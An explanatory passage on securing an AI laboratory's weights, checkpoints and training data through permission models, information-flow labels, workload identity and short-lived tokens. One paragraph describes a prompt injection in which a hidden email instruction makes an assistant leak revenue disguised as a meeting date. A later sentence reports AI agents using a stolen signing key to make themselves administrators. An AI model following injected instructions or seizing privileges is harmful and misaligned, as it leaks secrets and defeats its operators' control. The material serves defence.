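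The proof uses a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed how to represent the tape in an access matrix, with a principal for each square and rights for the symbols. Commands on the matrix imitate the machine's steps, and creating a principal makes the tape longer. They arranged the commands so that the right leaks exactly when the machine stops. Alan Turing had already proved that no method can determine, for every machine, whether it will stop. A method that could always detect leaks would determine this, so it can't exist either.

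The result means that no single method works for every possible set of commands, but it doesn't rule out answers for particular systems. If nobody can create principals or objects, for example, there are only finitely many matrices to check. The example laboratory has 56 possible permissions and so 2⁵⁶ matrices, or about 72 quadrillion. A real laboratory can't rely on that number staying fixed, because it constantly creates jobs and checkpoints. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found a method that works whenever each command makes only one basic change.

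### What Cedar can check

Designers of permission languages can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting what people can write and which questions the software has to answer. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed for this purpose. Cedar can express roles, attributes and relationships. Like AWS's policies, it refuses requests by default and lets a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and every decision finishes because the language has no general loops.

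To check a set of rules, Cedar translates them into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Suppose the laboratory rewrites its rules and wants to check that nobody's access has changed. Cedar creates a formula that is true for a request only if the old and new rules give different decisions on it. If the solver finds such a request, Cedar displays it as an example. If the solver proves that none exists, the two sets of rules are equivalent.

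In one of Cutler and colleagues' examples, a developer tidies up the rules of a to-do list application. Both the old and new rules stop interns from creating lists, but the solver finds that the new ones also stop interns from viewing lists they own. A developer could easily miss this mistake when reading the rules.

The laboratory could use the same method to look for any request, other than one from the inference server, that would be allowed to read W. If Ana left the line `resource.class == "checkpoint"` out of the rule above, the solver could return a request from an evaluation job to read W.

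Making this kind of checking reliable is quite hard. Groups in Cedar can belong to other groups, but never in a circle. The solver must be given this constraint, or it may report impossible problems, such as teams A and B belonging to each other. A formula that forbids circles among all possible groups would make the problem undecidable again, so Cedar's translation forbids them only among the finite number of groups and other items that the rules being checked can refer to. Cutler and colleagues proved on paper that this is enough. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable, so the solver misses no real problems, reports no false ones and can in principle always reach an answer.

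In tests on three small example applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. A laboratory could easily run such a check before every rule change, though a much larger rule set might take longer.

Ordinary permission decisions were much faster, at about 5 microseconds in a test modelled on Google Drive. Across the three applications, Cedar was about 29 to 35 times as fast as OpenFGA and 43 to 81 times as fast as Rego, a more flexible language. Most of the team worked at Amazon, and OpenFGA's developers told the team that the version tested was mainly for debugging. Rego's flexibility has a drawback, because it builds on Datalog, a language for which no method can always determine whether two programs are equivalent.

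Cedar's checks have limits too. The solver considers every possible set of labels, so it may report that an evaluation job could read W if somebody labelled W as a checkpoint. The laboratory can tell the solver to assume that W has the correct label, but then the result holds only if that assumption is true. The check also covers only the current rules, so if Ana can edit them, the laboratory has to rerun the check after each edit.

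If a rule refers to a label that an object doesn't have, the rule produces an error, and *How We Built Cedar* explains that Cedar ignores it when making the decision. Ignoring a "permit" rule is safe because Cedar refuses access by default, but ignoring a "forbid" rule can be dangerous. Suppose a rule forbids reading any dataset whose licence has expired, and Ben forgets to enter the expiry date for D2. Cedar will ignore the prohibition, and any "permit" rule that covers D2 will still apply. Cedar's validator can catch this kind of mistake in advance if the laboratory declares which labels each type of object must have and makes sure its data follow that declaration.

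### Which model suits which part of the laboratory

The laboratory needs only access control lists at its present size. Four lists with a total of ten entries would cover all 13 permissions. The other ways of writing rules become useful as the laboratory grows.

Lists will probably remain the best choice for W. It needs only two entries, one for the inference server and one for the release service, and seeing at a glance who has access is worth a little extra work. Roles suit people such as Ben, whose duties change slowly. If he leaves, an administrator can give the "data curator" role to his successor.

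Attributes or relationships suit C, where jobs and checkpoints appear too quickly to write a rule for each one. Attributes work better for rules with an end date, while relationships make it easier to list who has access and to handle nested groups and projects. For D2, the laboratory could combine a short list of readers with a "forbid" rule that takes effect when the hospital group's licence ends. Capabilities suit brief, narrow tasks, such as letting the coding agent read one file from D1 for an hour.

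Existing systems mix the permission models in similar ways. Google built the permission system for its cloud customers on top of Zanzibar, and several other Zanzibar users have built roles on it. NVIDIA's AIStore uses roles when it issues a token, but the token then works much like a capability.

Combining permission models can also give people access that the strictest model would deny. If W's access list has two entries but a forgotten role can also read W, everyone with that role has access, and so does anyone with a valid signed link. To find out who can read W, the laboratory must check every mechanism that can grant access. A "forbid" rule that overrides all of them would help only if every request for W passes through the system that enforces it.

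## Which permissions weights, checkpoints and training data need

Access rules can only be as precise as the operations they mention. The example laboratory has so far used two, reading and writing, and both are too broad. A program that counts checkpoints does not need to read their contents, and a job that saves a new checkpoint does not need permission to destroy old ones.

### Twelve operations instead of two

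The table below divides reading and writing into twelve operations. The right-hand column gives the harm a thief or a faulty program could do with only that permission.

| Operation | Harm it allows alone |
|---|---|
| List names | Reveals projects and partners, such as a folder named after the hospital group |
| Read metadata (size, date, owner, labels) | Reveals roughly how many weights a model has |
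| Run the model without receiving its weights | Dangerous answers, and answers that repeat training data |
| Read the bytes | Disclosed patient records, or weights that run without the developer's safeguards |
| Copy out | A copy beyond the laboratory's control |
| Create | A full disk, or a planted file that another program loads |
| Append | Poisoned examples in a dataset |
| Overwrite | Altered or ruined contents under a trusted name |
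| Delete | Loss of anything that has no backup |
| Promote | An unsafe or altered checkpoint in front of users |
| Change labels | Access for the wrong jobs, or a good checkpoint marked as rubbish |
| Change permissions | Any of the other eleven |

"Running the model" needs a strict definition because it could mean either invoking the model or executing it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two. Invoking a program means asking it for a service. Executing it means fetching its instructions and following them, which Biba counted as a form of reading. Ana invokes the model when she sends a question to the inference server, and executes it if she loads W onto her own machine.

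In Wu and Morin's description of Eli Lilly's Model Gateway, a user invokes a model by submitting a request. The platform queues the request, runs the model and stores the result for the user to collect. It also logs the input to every run. That log needs its own protection because the inputs could include molecules the company has not published.

Copying out differs from reading because some stores can copy an object to another account without sending the bytes to the requester. Somebody with permission only to copy could therefore export W without reading it. It is harder to permit reading while forbidding copying. The inference server has to read W, and the store cannot control where the server then sends the bytes, so the laboratory has to block the server's routes to outside networks.

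In many object stores, the same upload command creates a new object or replaces an existing one with the same name. Permission to create therefore includes permission to overwrite, unless the store can refuse an upload whose name is already in use.

### Training data: add, amend, approve

Adding, amending and approving training data each require a different permission. An import job adds new documents to the dataset, and Ben amends it by correcting or removing documents. Ruth, a data reviewer at the laboratory, approves a version for training but cannot change it. Neither Ben nor the import job can approve anything.

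When Ruth approves a version, the store freezes it by keeping a copy that nobody can alter, and records the copy's hash. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if the file does. The training job may read only frozen versions. RAND recommends hashes, checksums and digital signatures for checking that nobody has altered model weights, and these work equally well for datasets.

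Freezing prevents the data from changing between inspection and training. Somebody who steals Ben's credential can still poison the working copy of D1, but cannot alter a version that Ruth has already approved, and the poisoned documents reach the next version only if she fails to catch them. She may well miss them, because a few hundred bad documents are hard to find among billions, so the separate approval mainly removes the attacker's easiest route.

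The frozen version also lets the laboratory work out afterwards which models were trained on a bad document. Alnasir (2026), in *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, advises automatically recording the dataset version, code version, random seeds and software environment of every run. If Ruth discovers in June that version 7 of D1 contained poison, the laboratory can list every run that used it from these records.

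Freezing makes it harder to remove a record when a patient or the hospital group asks. Ben can delete the record from the working copy, but every frozen version still contains it. The laboratory will have to delete those versions and freeze new ones. Nobody should hold permission to delete frozen versions from day to day, so the laboratory needs an exceptional procedure for this.

### Checkpoints and the files around them

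The training job needs permission to create checkpoints and to read them back after a crash, but it never needs to overwrite or delete them. Somebody else has to delete them, because the 7,800 checkpoints from a run like Llama 3 405B's would fill about 6.3 petabytes with weights alone.

A separate retention process can delete old checkpoints. It needs permission to list checkpoints with their dates and to delete them, but not to read their contents, so a thief who steals its credential cannot take the model. If the process keeps only the latest 50 checkpoints, an intruder who can only create checkpoints could upload 50 worthless ones and cause it to delete every good one. Deleting only checkpoints more than 30 days old avoids this, although the worthless files could still fill the disk and stop the run.

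Alnasir warns that default permissions are rarely enough on a cluster with many users, because a training run's intermediate files, logs, checkpoints and trained models may all contain sensitive information. One risk is membership inference, an attack that can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the dataset is medical, knowing that it includes someone's record may reveal their illness.

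The protection a file needs depends on what a reader could learn from it and what a writer could change through it.

- **Optimiser state** lets a thief continue the training, and somebody who alters it can change the weights indirectly.
- **Adapters** are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when a server loads them alongside the main ones. An adapter trained on D2 may reveal something about the patients, even if it is a thousandth of the size of W. Anyone who can replace an adapter can change what the model does without touching W.
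- **Caches** on the training machines' disks hold the same tokens as the dataset, so they need the same restrictions on reading. Alnasir recommends clearing temporary copies of clinical data when the job finishes.
- **Backups** need the same restrictions as the originals, on both reading and writing.

Some data needs protection from changes but little secrecy. A reader can learn almost nothing about the model from the recorded hash of W, so the laboratory could publish it. But anybody who can change both W and the hash can hide the change to W. Evaluation scores may not need much secrecy either, but they influence which checkpoint the laboratory releases.

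### Release weights

Only the release service should be able to write to W, and only servers, not people, should be able to read it. RAND recommends keeping weights on secure servers instead of local devices, isolating the storage from outside access, and maintaining a central inventory of the models in production. The inventory matters because rules for W do not cover forgotten copies.

Even the release service does not need to overwrite anything. It can create each release under a new name, so the previous one is still available if the new one is faulty. Two people should have to approve the choice of which checkpoint to promote.

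### The complete table

The laboratory now has eleven principals, including Ruth, the import job, the retention process and a policy service, which is a program that applies changes to labels and permissions. In the table, "see" covers two permissions, listing names and reading metadata. For a dataset, "promote" means approving a version for training.

| Principal | D1 (web text) | D2 (medical) | C (checkpoints) | W (release weights) | Permissions |
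|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, researcher | see | see | see | see, run | 9 |
| Ben, data curator | see, read, overwrite, delete | see, read, overwrite, delete | – | – | 10 |
| Ruth, data reviewer | see, read, promote | see, read, promote | – | – | 8 |
| Import job | append | append | – | – | 2 |
| Training job | read frozen versions | read frozen versions | see, read, create | – | 6 |
| Evaluation job | – | – | read | – | 1 |
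| Inference server | – | – | – | read | 1 |
| Release service | – | – | read, promote | create | 3 |
| Coding agent | read frozen versions | – | – | – | 1 |
| Retention process | – | – | see, delete | – | 3 |
| Policy service | change labels, change permissions | change labels, change permissions | change labels, change permissions | change labels, change permissions | 8 |

The table grants 52 permissions, just under a tenth of the 528 possible with eleven principals, four objects and twelve operations. No principal may copy anything out, and none may overwrite or delete W. Someone who steals the training job's credential can still read both datasets and every checkpoint, which is a serious loss, but can no longer destroy the run.

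The finer table has two drawbacks. Three principals can now read the medical data, up from two in the earlier matrix, because Ruth has to see the records to review them. The policy service is also a new target. It cannot read any files, but a thief who controls it could grant any other principal every permission.

### Three awkward requests

Suppose a processor fails and stops a training run while it is saving the checkpoint for step 12,100, leaving a broken file. The last complete checkpoint is from step 12,000. The restarted job has permission to read C, so it loads that checkpoint and continues. When it reaches step 12,100 again, it tries to save under the same name as the broken file. The store rejects the upload, and the run stops again.

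The engineer on duty will be tempted to give the job permission to overwrite checkpoints, and may forget to revoke it later. The job can avoid needing this permission by including the attempt number in each checkpoint's name. It should also write a small completion record after every successful save, so that a restarted job can detect a broken checkpoint without having to delete it.

It is safer for the restart to accept only a checkpoint whose hash the training job has reported to the program that starts jobs. The restart should not load whichever file in C is newest, because an intruder who can create checkpoints could have planted it. Checking hashes this way fails if the intruder controls the training job. The restart must also use the same frozen datasets as before. If the hospital group withdrew its licence that evening, the job's request for D2 will fail, and the run should stay stopped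 until somebody decides what to do.

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, so they need the raw weights as well as answers from an inference server. They need to see the activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next, and often want to change some of them to see what happens.

The laboratory can give the permission to a job rather than to the researcher. She submits code, which runs on an isolated machine that may read one checkpoint, and she receives the results through a channel with a size limit. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, exporting 810 gigabytes would take more than two years. Compression would shorten that, so somebody should still review large or repetitive outputs.

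Sending her the activations instead of the weights would protect the weights less than it seems to. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix with *n* columns, anyone who has *n* linearly independent inputs and the matching outputs can calculate the entire matrix. Unlimited access to activations is therefore close to permission to read the weights. For many questions, a smaller model or an old checkpoint would work just as well, and the laboratory could share those more freely.

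An independent institute wants to test the model before its release and asks for a copy of W. Permission to run one named version is usually enough. The laboratory can set up a separate inference server for the institute. This gives one more system read access to W, but the weights stay in the building.

The institute may need to keep its test questions secret from the laboratory, whose staff could otherwise train the model to pass. The logs of that server should therefore be closed to Ana and her colleagues. Some tests also involve training, for example to find out whether a little fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards. The institute could submit its training examples to a service that creates an adapter and lets the institute run the result without downloading it. This is risky even without theft, because the institute could then ask a model without safeguards for dangerous answers.

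The table does not show another difficulty with the evaluator. The laboratory trained the model on D2, which the hospital group never agreed to let the institute see.

### Permissions that follow data into a model

Suppose the laboratory trains a model M on D1 and D2. Write R(*x*) for the set of people who may learn the contents of *x*. If M might repeat what it learned, then

R(M) ⊆ R(D1) ∩ R(D2).

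Anyone who may use M must be entitled to know what both datasets contain. R(D) is the set of people entitled to know what dataset D contains, and it can include people who don't have permission to read D. D1 is only web text, so R(D1) is everyone, including Ana, who has no permission to read D1 because her work doesn't require it. Under the hospital group's licence, R(D2) is Ben and Ruth, so only they may use M. The table breaks this rule by letting Ana run W, and the laboratory will break it too if it sells access to customers.

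In *Position*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), all at Microsoft, want companies to enforce the rule strictly. Their subject is fine-tuning a public model on a company's internal documents. For example, the documents might include pay policies that only the personnel department may read. If Bob, an employee in another department, gets access to the fine-tuned model and asks about pay, its answers can reveal what the files contain even though the company's file permissions are still in place.

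Bhatt and colleagues argue, first, that models leak. Researchers have repeatedly extracted training text from language models, and larger models tend to memorise more. A model can also paraphrase a secret, perhaps in reply to an innocent question. Second, they argue that the usual defences only lower the chance of a leak. For instance, a filter on the model's answers can check for things like identity numbers, but it cannot determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document that Bob may not read. They conclude that a person should get a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document used to tune it.

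This leaves the company to choose a set of documents and a set of users such that every user may read every document. Mathematicians call such a pair of sets a biclique. Finding the largest one is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in all cases, so the team uses a shortcut:

1. Take one of the access lists that already exist in the company.
2. Collect every document that everyone on that list may read.
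3. Add any other users who may read all of those documents.
4. Multiply the number of users by the number of documents.
5. Repeat for each different access list, and choose the pair with the largest product.

Suppose a company has 50 employees. All of them may read 60 general documents, 20 engineers may also read 30 technical ones, and 5 personnel staff may also read 10 about pay. Multiplying readers by documents gives 50 × 60 = 3,000 for everyone, 20 × 90 = 1,800 for the engineers, and 5 × 70 = 350 for personnel. The shortcut therefore chooses a model for the whole company, trained on none of the technical documents. With 100 more technical documents, the engineers' product would be 20 × 190 = 3,800, and the model would be for them instead. An administrator who knows who the model is for can skip this calculation, name the users, and let the program collect the documents they may all read.

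Bhatt and colleagues report that Microsoft offers a first version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product that lets companies fine-tune models on their own data. This is evidence that the rule is practical, at least where a few access lists cover most documents. It is weaker evidence that the models are useful, since the paper gives no figures on their quality or on how many companies use them. The team also acknowledges that access lists change and may contain mistakes, which a model inherits.

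The team calls the approach "participant-aware" because it also requires that, if an assistant drafts a message from Alice to Bob, both of them be entitled to see everything the assistant uses. In the paper's example, Bob hides an instruction in an email that makes Alice's assistant encode a project's revenue of 7 million dollars as a proposed meeting date of 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong with the draft and sends it.

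A Microsoft group had stated the underlying rule two years earlier. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, observed that only users with access to the whole dataset can safely use a model trained on it. They based this on a property called non-interference. Let D_U be the part of a dataset D that every member of a group U may read, and let *f*(*x*, D, U) be the system's answer to the group's question *x*. The system has the property if, for any two datasets D and D′ and any set of answers S,

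D_U = D′_U implies Pr[*f*(*x*, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[*f*(*x*, D′, U) ∈ S].

Changing the data that the group may not read must not change the probability of any answer. M fails this test for Ana, because if Ben replaced D2 with data from different patients and the laboratory retrained M, some of the answers she receives would probably change.

### Denning's lattice

The intersection rule is a special case of the theory in Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman had just shown that no general method can determine whether a right will leak, and Denning looked for restrictions that would make a system's security easy to decide.

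In this model, every object has a security class, and A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. If a program combines information from classes A and B, the result belongs to A ⊕ B, the least restrictive class into which both may flow. This class is their least upper bound. A finite set of classes with these properties, and a lowest class whose information may flow anywhere, forms a lattice.

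Denning gives the example of a system with medical, financial and criminal records. A result calculated from medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, and may flow only into objects that carry at least those two labels. For the laboratory, the class of M is the class of D1 ⊕ the class of D2. When a label is a list of permitted readers, a shorter list is more restrictive, so ⊕ is the intersection of the lists. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) uses the same construction for the documents that AI agents handle.

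Labels can be fixed or can change with an object's contents. If W has the fixed label "anyone may use this", the system must refuse to build W from D2, which is restricted. If C's label can change, the system can build C from D2 and add D2's restrictions to C's label. People need fixed labels because, as Denning pointed out, a user without clearance could otherwise gain it by reading top secret data.

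ADEPT, the system that labelled new files automatically, apparently let a program that had read top secret files write into an existing file with a lower label. In the laboratory, a training job could do the same by overwriting an old checkpoint labelled "D1 only". The store can prevent this by letting jobs create new checkpoints but not overwrite old ones, and by working out each new checkpoint's label itself.

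Information can also flow without anyone copying it. If the release service chooses checkpoint 412 because it scored best on questions about D2's patients, the choice depends on D2. Denning called this an implicit flow. The flow here is probably too small to matter, but a strict rule would quickly extend to cases like this.

### The same idea for integrity

Biba's report for MITRE applied similar reasoning to protection from improper changes. It distinguished direct threats, such as overwriting a program's data, from indirect ones, in which a program relies on data or code that a hostile party supplied. Biba's everyday example of an indirect threat was poison hidden in somebody's food. AI researchers also arrived at this comparison when they named data poisoning. Detecting an indirect threat requires knowing where information came from and how it reached the system.

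Biba's strictest policy gives every principal and object an integrity level. A principal may read only from its own level or higher, so a trusted program never relies on untrusted data. It may write only to its own level or lower, so an untrusted program never alters trusted data. A milder policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

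Neither policy fits a laboratory that trains on web text. Anyone can publish a web page, so D1 has a low integrity level. The strict policy bars a trusted training job from reading D1. The milder one lets the job read D1 but lowers the job to D1's level, so it can no longer write a checkpoint that the laboratory trusts. An integrity label is a list of possible writers, and these lists combine by union. W has one direct writer in the table, but its full list also has everyone who can affect it indirectly, including every author whose page the crawler collected.

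David Clark and David Wilson proposed a more practical policy in 1987. They argued that computer security had concentrated on the secrecy the military wanted and neglected the integrity businesses need. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a change that is made through a program someone has checked and that leaves the data in a valid state. For example, a bank clerk cannot edit a balance directly, but can make a transfer that subtracts an amount from one account and adds it to another.

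The rules for training data follow this pattern: the import job and Ben's editing tools are the approved ways to change D1, Ruth's approval separates the duties, and the log records who did what. Low-integrity text can then become training data the laboratory is willing to use. Biba's levels show why that step is needed, and Clark and Wilson's policy gives a way to do it, although a careless reviewer can make the procedure worthless.

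### Labels that only accumulate

A model's list of permitted readers can get shorter, but never longer, as a laboratory adds data sources. Suppose that 1,000 people work at a company where each data source is open to a random half of them. A model trained on one source has 500 permitted readers, a model trained on two has about 250, and a model trained on ten has about one. Real access lists overlap much more, but a single restricted source is enough to close a model to nearly everyone, as D2 does to M.

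Researchers call this label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico et al., 2026) measured it in simulated groups of AI agents that pass information to each other. Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls (uses of an outside program). Some calls brought in sensitive information, and any agent that received some was labelled sensitive for the rest of the task. The paper measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that were sensitive or came from a sensitive agent, because a strict policy might block those calls.

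With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing all messages through one central agent raised the loss by about 5 percentage points over an ideal network, and arranging them in a ring raised it by about 3. Giving the sensitive tools to a few specific agents helped. Using more agents reduced the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. None of these changes stopped the spread, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a safe way to remove the labels.

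The simulation used no real language models and only two labels, so its percentages are rough guides at best. Its conclusion probably applies even more strongly to training, because an administrator can keep two agents apart, but ordinary training lets every batch of data affect the same weights.

#### Reviewed declassification

Declassification is a deliberate decision to let more people see something. *Secure Serverless Computing Using Dynamic Information Flow Control* (2018) gives the example of a credit agency that publishes how many consumers fall into each band of credit scores. The result is calculated from everybody's records, so it should carry all their restrictions, but it reveals a negligible amount about any one person. The paper's system lets a specific function lower a label from one specified level to another. This gives up non-interference, and the safety of the result depends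 on whoever approved the function.

A model is much harder to judge than a table of totals, because nobody can list everything it might reveal. The laboratory could test whether W repeats patient records and show the results to the hospital group, which would then decide whether customers may use W. The group's decision should cover only that release and not C, because nobody has tested C's other checkpoints. Ana should not be able to make the decision, because the data are not hers and she wants the model released.

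Software can help the reviewer. *GIF* (2026) describes a method for estimating how strongly each confidential token influenced a language model's answer. A separate component then uses the estimate to decide whether to release the answer, because strong influence can be acceptable when a user's request requires the private information.

#### Separate adapters

The laboratory could instead train the main model on D1 alone and train a separate adapter on D2. Anyone may then use the main model, but only those entitled to see D2 may use it with the adapter. Several research groups have proposed designs of this kind. One such design, Fleshman and Van Durme's AdapterSwap, which *Permit* (2026) cites, is also meant to allow data to be removed later. If the hospital group ends the licence, the laboratory can delete the adapter. If the main model had been trained on D2, the laboratory might have to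 retrain it from scratch.

This works well only when there are few groups of users. Wutschitz and colleagues considered fine-tuning a separate model for every group that might work together, but ten people can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups. They preferred retrieval, in which the restricted documents stay in a store and the system looks up only those that the current users may read. In tests on two collections of scientific articles, retrieval gave the best results of the methods that met the strict standard. Changes in permissions also take effect without retraining. Bhatt and colleagues see retrieval more as an addition to fine-tuning than a replacement, because they think fine-tuning is more effective at teaching a model a specialist subject.

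#### Filters and privacy guarantees

Another option is to train one model on everything and limit what it reveals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a model's activations differ measurably with the user's permissions, and they steer the activations towards the pattern for those permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) warns that a model may appear to respect access rules and then fail on real data or detailed policies. Methods like these may reduce accidental leaks, but they run on the inference server, so somebody who can read the weights can run the model without them.

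Differential privacy changes the training itself. The training program limits how much each person's data can influence the weights and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, the method guarantees

Pr[*f*(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*f*(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where *f*(D) is the trained model, S is any set of possible models, and δ is a very small number. The smaller ε is, the less the model can reveal about whether that person's data were there. At ε = 1, one person's data can multiply a probability by at most about 2.7. At ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000. Wutschitz and colleagues say that only values up to 1 offer meaningful protection in theory, but that values up to 10 have stopped actual attacks in practice. Once the owner of the data accepts a value, they are willing to treat the training as a declassification.

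Differential privacy's guarantee covers one person at a time, and it weakens when a secret appears in many people's data. If ten employees have each written about the same confidential project, an ε of 1 for each becomes an ε of 10 for the project. Bhatt and colleagues therefore consider differential privacy unsuitable for company secrets, because enough noise to hide them would make the model useless. The method suits D2 better because most facts in a patient's record concern only that patient, though relatives and shared doctors create some overlap.

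An adapter is probably the simplest answer for the laboratory, because D2 has one owner and a small group of permitted users. The job that trains the adapter has to load the main model first, so the table will need to list two readers for W instead of one.

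## Issuing, limiting and withdrawing credentials

The store can enforce the training job's row in the finer table only if the job presents its own credential and that credential permits only what the row allows. The laboratory therefore has to deliver a credential to a program that has just started, and cancel the credential when the run ends.

It is easy to put a permanent key in the job's settings, but keys stored this way tend to leak. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, scanned 972,546 public apps on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. They flagged 936 whose developers had followed the official advice on storing secrets but whose publicly readable logs might still reveal them. They checked a sample by hand and found that many of the leaks were real.

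### From a running program to an identity

Workload identity avoids the stored key by giving a program a credential on the evidence of where and how it is running. SPIFFE is an open standard for such identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. A central SPIRE server keeps a registry of programs and the keys for signing identities, and a helper program runs on every machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out the sequence, which for the training job would go like this:

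1. An administrator registers the job: a process that Kubernetes runs under the account `train`, on a machine in the training group, gets the identity "training job".
2. When a machine starts, its helper proves to the server which machine it is. On Amazon's cloud, the helper sends an identity document from Amazon, and the server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. On the laboratory's own hardware, a private key in a security chip can do the same.
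3. The server sends the helper signed certificates for the programs that may run on that machine.
4. Kubernetes, which is the scheduler here, starts the training job. The job asks the helper for an identity and presents no password.
5. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, and asks Kubernetes which account the process runs under.
6. If the answers match the registry, the helper gives the job its certificate and private key.

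The scheduler attests to the training job's identity, so anyone who can make the scheduler run code under the account `train` gets that identity. Ana can do this, and so can the coding agent if it can edit her job files.

Someone with root access to a training machine could probably deceive the helper or copy the certificates it holds. But the server sends each machine only the identities registered for it, so someone with root access to the coding agent's machine can't obtain the training job's identity, whereas under AUTH_SYS they could claim to be anyone.

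SPIRE can also issue an identity as a signed token, but SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible because someone who intercepts a token can use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many internet standards, is working on a common design for workload identity. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) was still a draft in July. Its companion draft, *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026), requires a program to prove that it holds the private key, so a copied certificate is useless by itself.

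### From an identity to a storage token

The certificate establishes only that the request comes from the training job. The job then exchanges the certificate for a storage token with the right permissions.

Google's cloud can narrow a storage token in this way. Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes a list of up to ten rules, each with a bucket, the most that the token may do there, and an optional condition. The training job needs three:

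| Bucket | Most the token may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | View | Name starts with `frozen/` |
| D2 | View | Name starts with `frozen/` |
| C | View and create | Name starts with `run-17/` |

The token belongs to an account that has permissions of its own, and the boundary can only take some away:

R(token) = R(account) ∩ R(boundary).

The third condition is easy to get wrong because a request to list checkpoints applies to the bucket, whose name does not start with `run-17/`. The job could therefore read its checkpoints but not list them. A restarted job would fail to find its latest checkpoint, and an engineer in a hurry might delete the condition. Google's remedy is to add a second test on the prefix that the job asks to list. The method works only for Cloud Storage, so other Google services need separate accounts.

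Amazon's cloud has a similar mechanism. A principal temporarily assumes a role and can add a "session policy" that narrows the role's permissions for that session. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which the role allows listing, reading, uploading and deleting, but the session policy omits deletion, so the principal can't delete anything during the session. The principal might still destroy a checkpoint by uploading another under the same name.

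When a caller assumes a role in AWS, the role's permissions replace the caller's own. If the coding agent may assume the release service's role, it can do whatever the release service can, even if the table lists few permissions for the agent itself. An audit therefore has to treat anyone who may assume a role as having all of that role's permissions.

If a training job receives a broad token and is supposed to narrow it itself, a thief who controls the job can use the broad one. Google's developer documentation suggests having a separate service, called a broker, hold the broad access and hand out narrow tokens, but the broker then becomes one of the laboratory's most valuable targets.

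Sometimes a training job can save its results without a token. The platform Replicate, for example, creates the new model itself and never passes the token to the training app. Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face's AutoTrain, an app that trains models for users, instead asks for write access to the user's account so that it can upload the finished model.

### How long a stolen token works

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime *L*, the time remaining is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *L*, with an average of *L*/2. That is about 183 days for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour token.

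The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, published by CNCF, which hosts the project, gives one hour as the default lifetime of SPIRE identities. Short lifetimes help most when someone finds a leaked credential after a delay. If a token with lifetime *L* is equally likely to leak at any point in that lifetime, the chance that it still works after a delay *d* is 1 − *d*/*L*, or zero if *d* is longer than *L*. If a thief finds a one-year key in a log a day after it leaked, there is a 99.7% chance that it still works, whereas a one-hour token would have expired.

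Short-lived tokens help less against a thief who is ready to act. In 30 minutes, a connection of one gigabit per second can carry 225 gigabytes, a little over a quarter of Llama 3 405B's weights. Inside the data centre, the thief might need only seconds to copy all the weights. The store may also let a download finish if it began before the token expired.

A run of 54 days needs 1,296 one-hour tokens, so the job must be able to request new ones without a person's help. A thief who controls the job, or who has stolen the credential it uses to request tokens, can keep requesting them too, until somebody notices and blocks the requests.

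A stolen signing key is worse than any stolen token. SPIRE's server signs the identities of every program in the laboratory, and a thief with its key can forge a release-service certificate that is valid for years. The thief never contacts the server, so the server has no record of the certificate, and deleting the release service from the registry doesn't invalidate it. The laboratory has to replace the key, make every service reject the old one, and issue new certificates to all its legitimate programs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a stolen signing key to make themselves administrators.

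### Withdrawing a credential early

How quickly the laboratory can withdraw a token depends mostly on whether the store looks up permissions at each request or reads them from the token. AWS looks them up, so removing a role's permissions also disables tokens already issued for that role, though the change can take a few minutes, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

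This stops everyone using the role. To be able to stop only one run, the laboratory can attach a "source identity", such as `run-17`, when that run's session begins. The holder cannot change it, and it carries over if the holder uses the session to assume another role. An administrator can then deny every request from `run-17` while other runs continue. If the bucket has its own policy that grants access, the administrator must add the denial there too.

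AWS also has a command that cancels all of a role's current sessions, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that it does not affect sessions that begin afterwards. A thief who can still assume the role can start a new session within seconds, so the laboratory should block requests for new tokens before cancelling the existing sessions.

Long sessions can outlast a person's employment. Role sessions on AWS last one hour by default, but administrators can extend the limit to 12. If an employee starts a 12-hour session at 4 p.m. on their last day, it will work until 4 a.m. unless someone revokes the session as well as closing the account.

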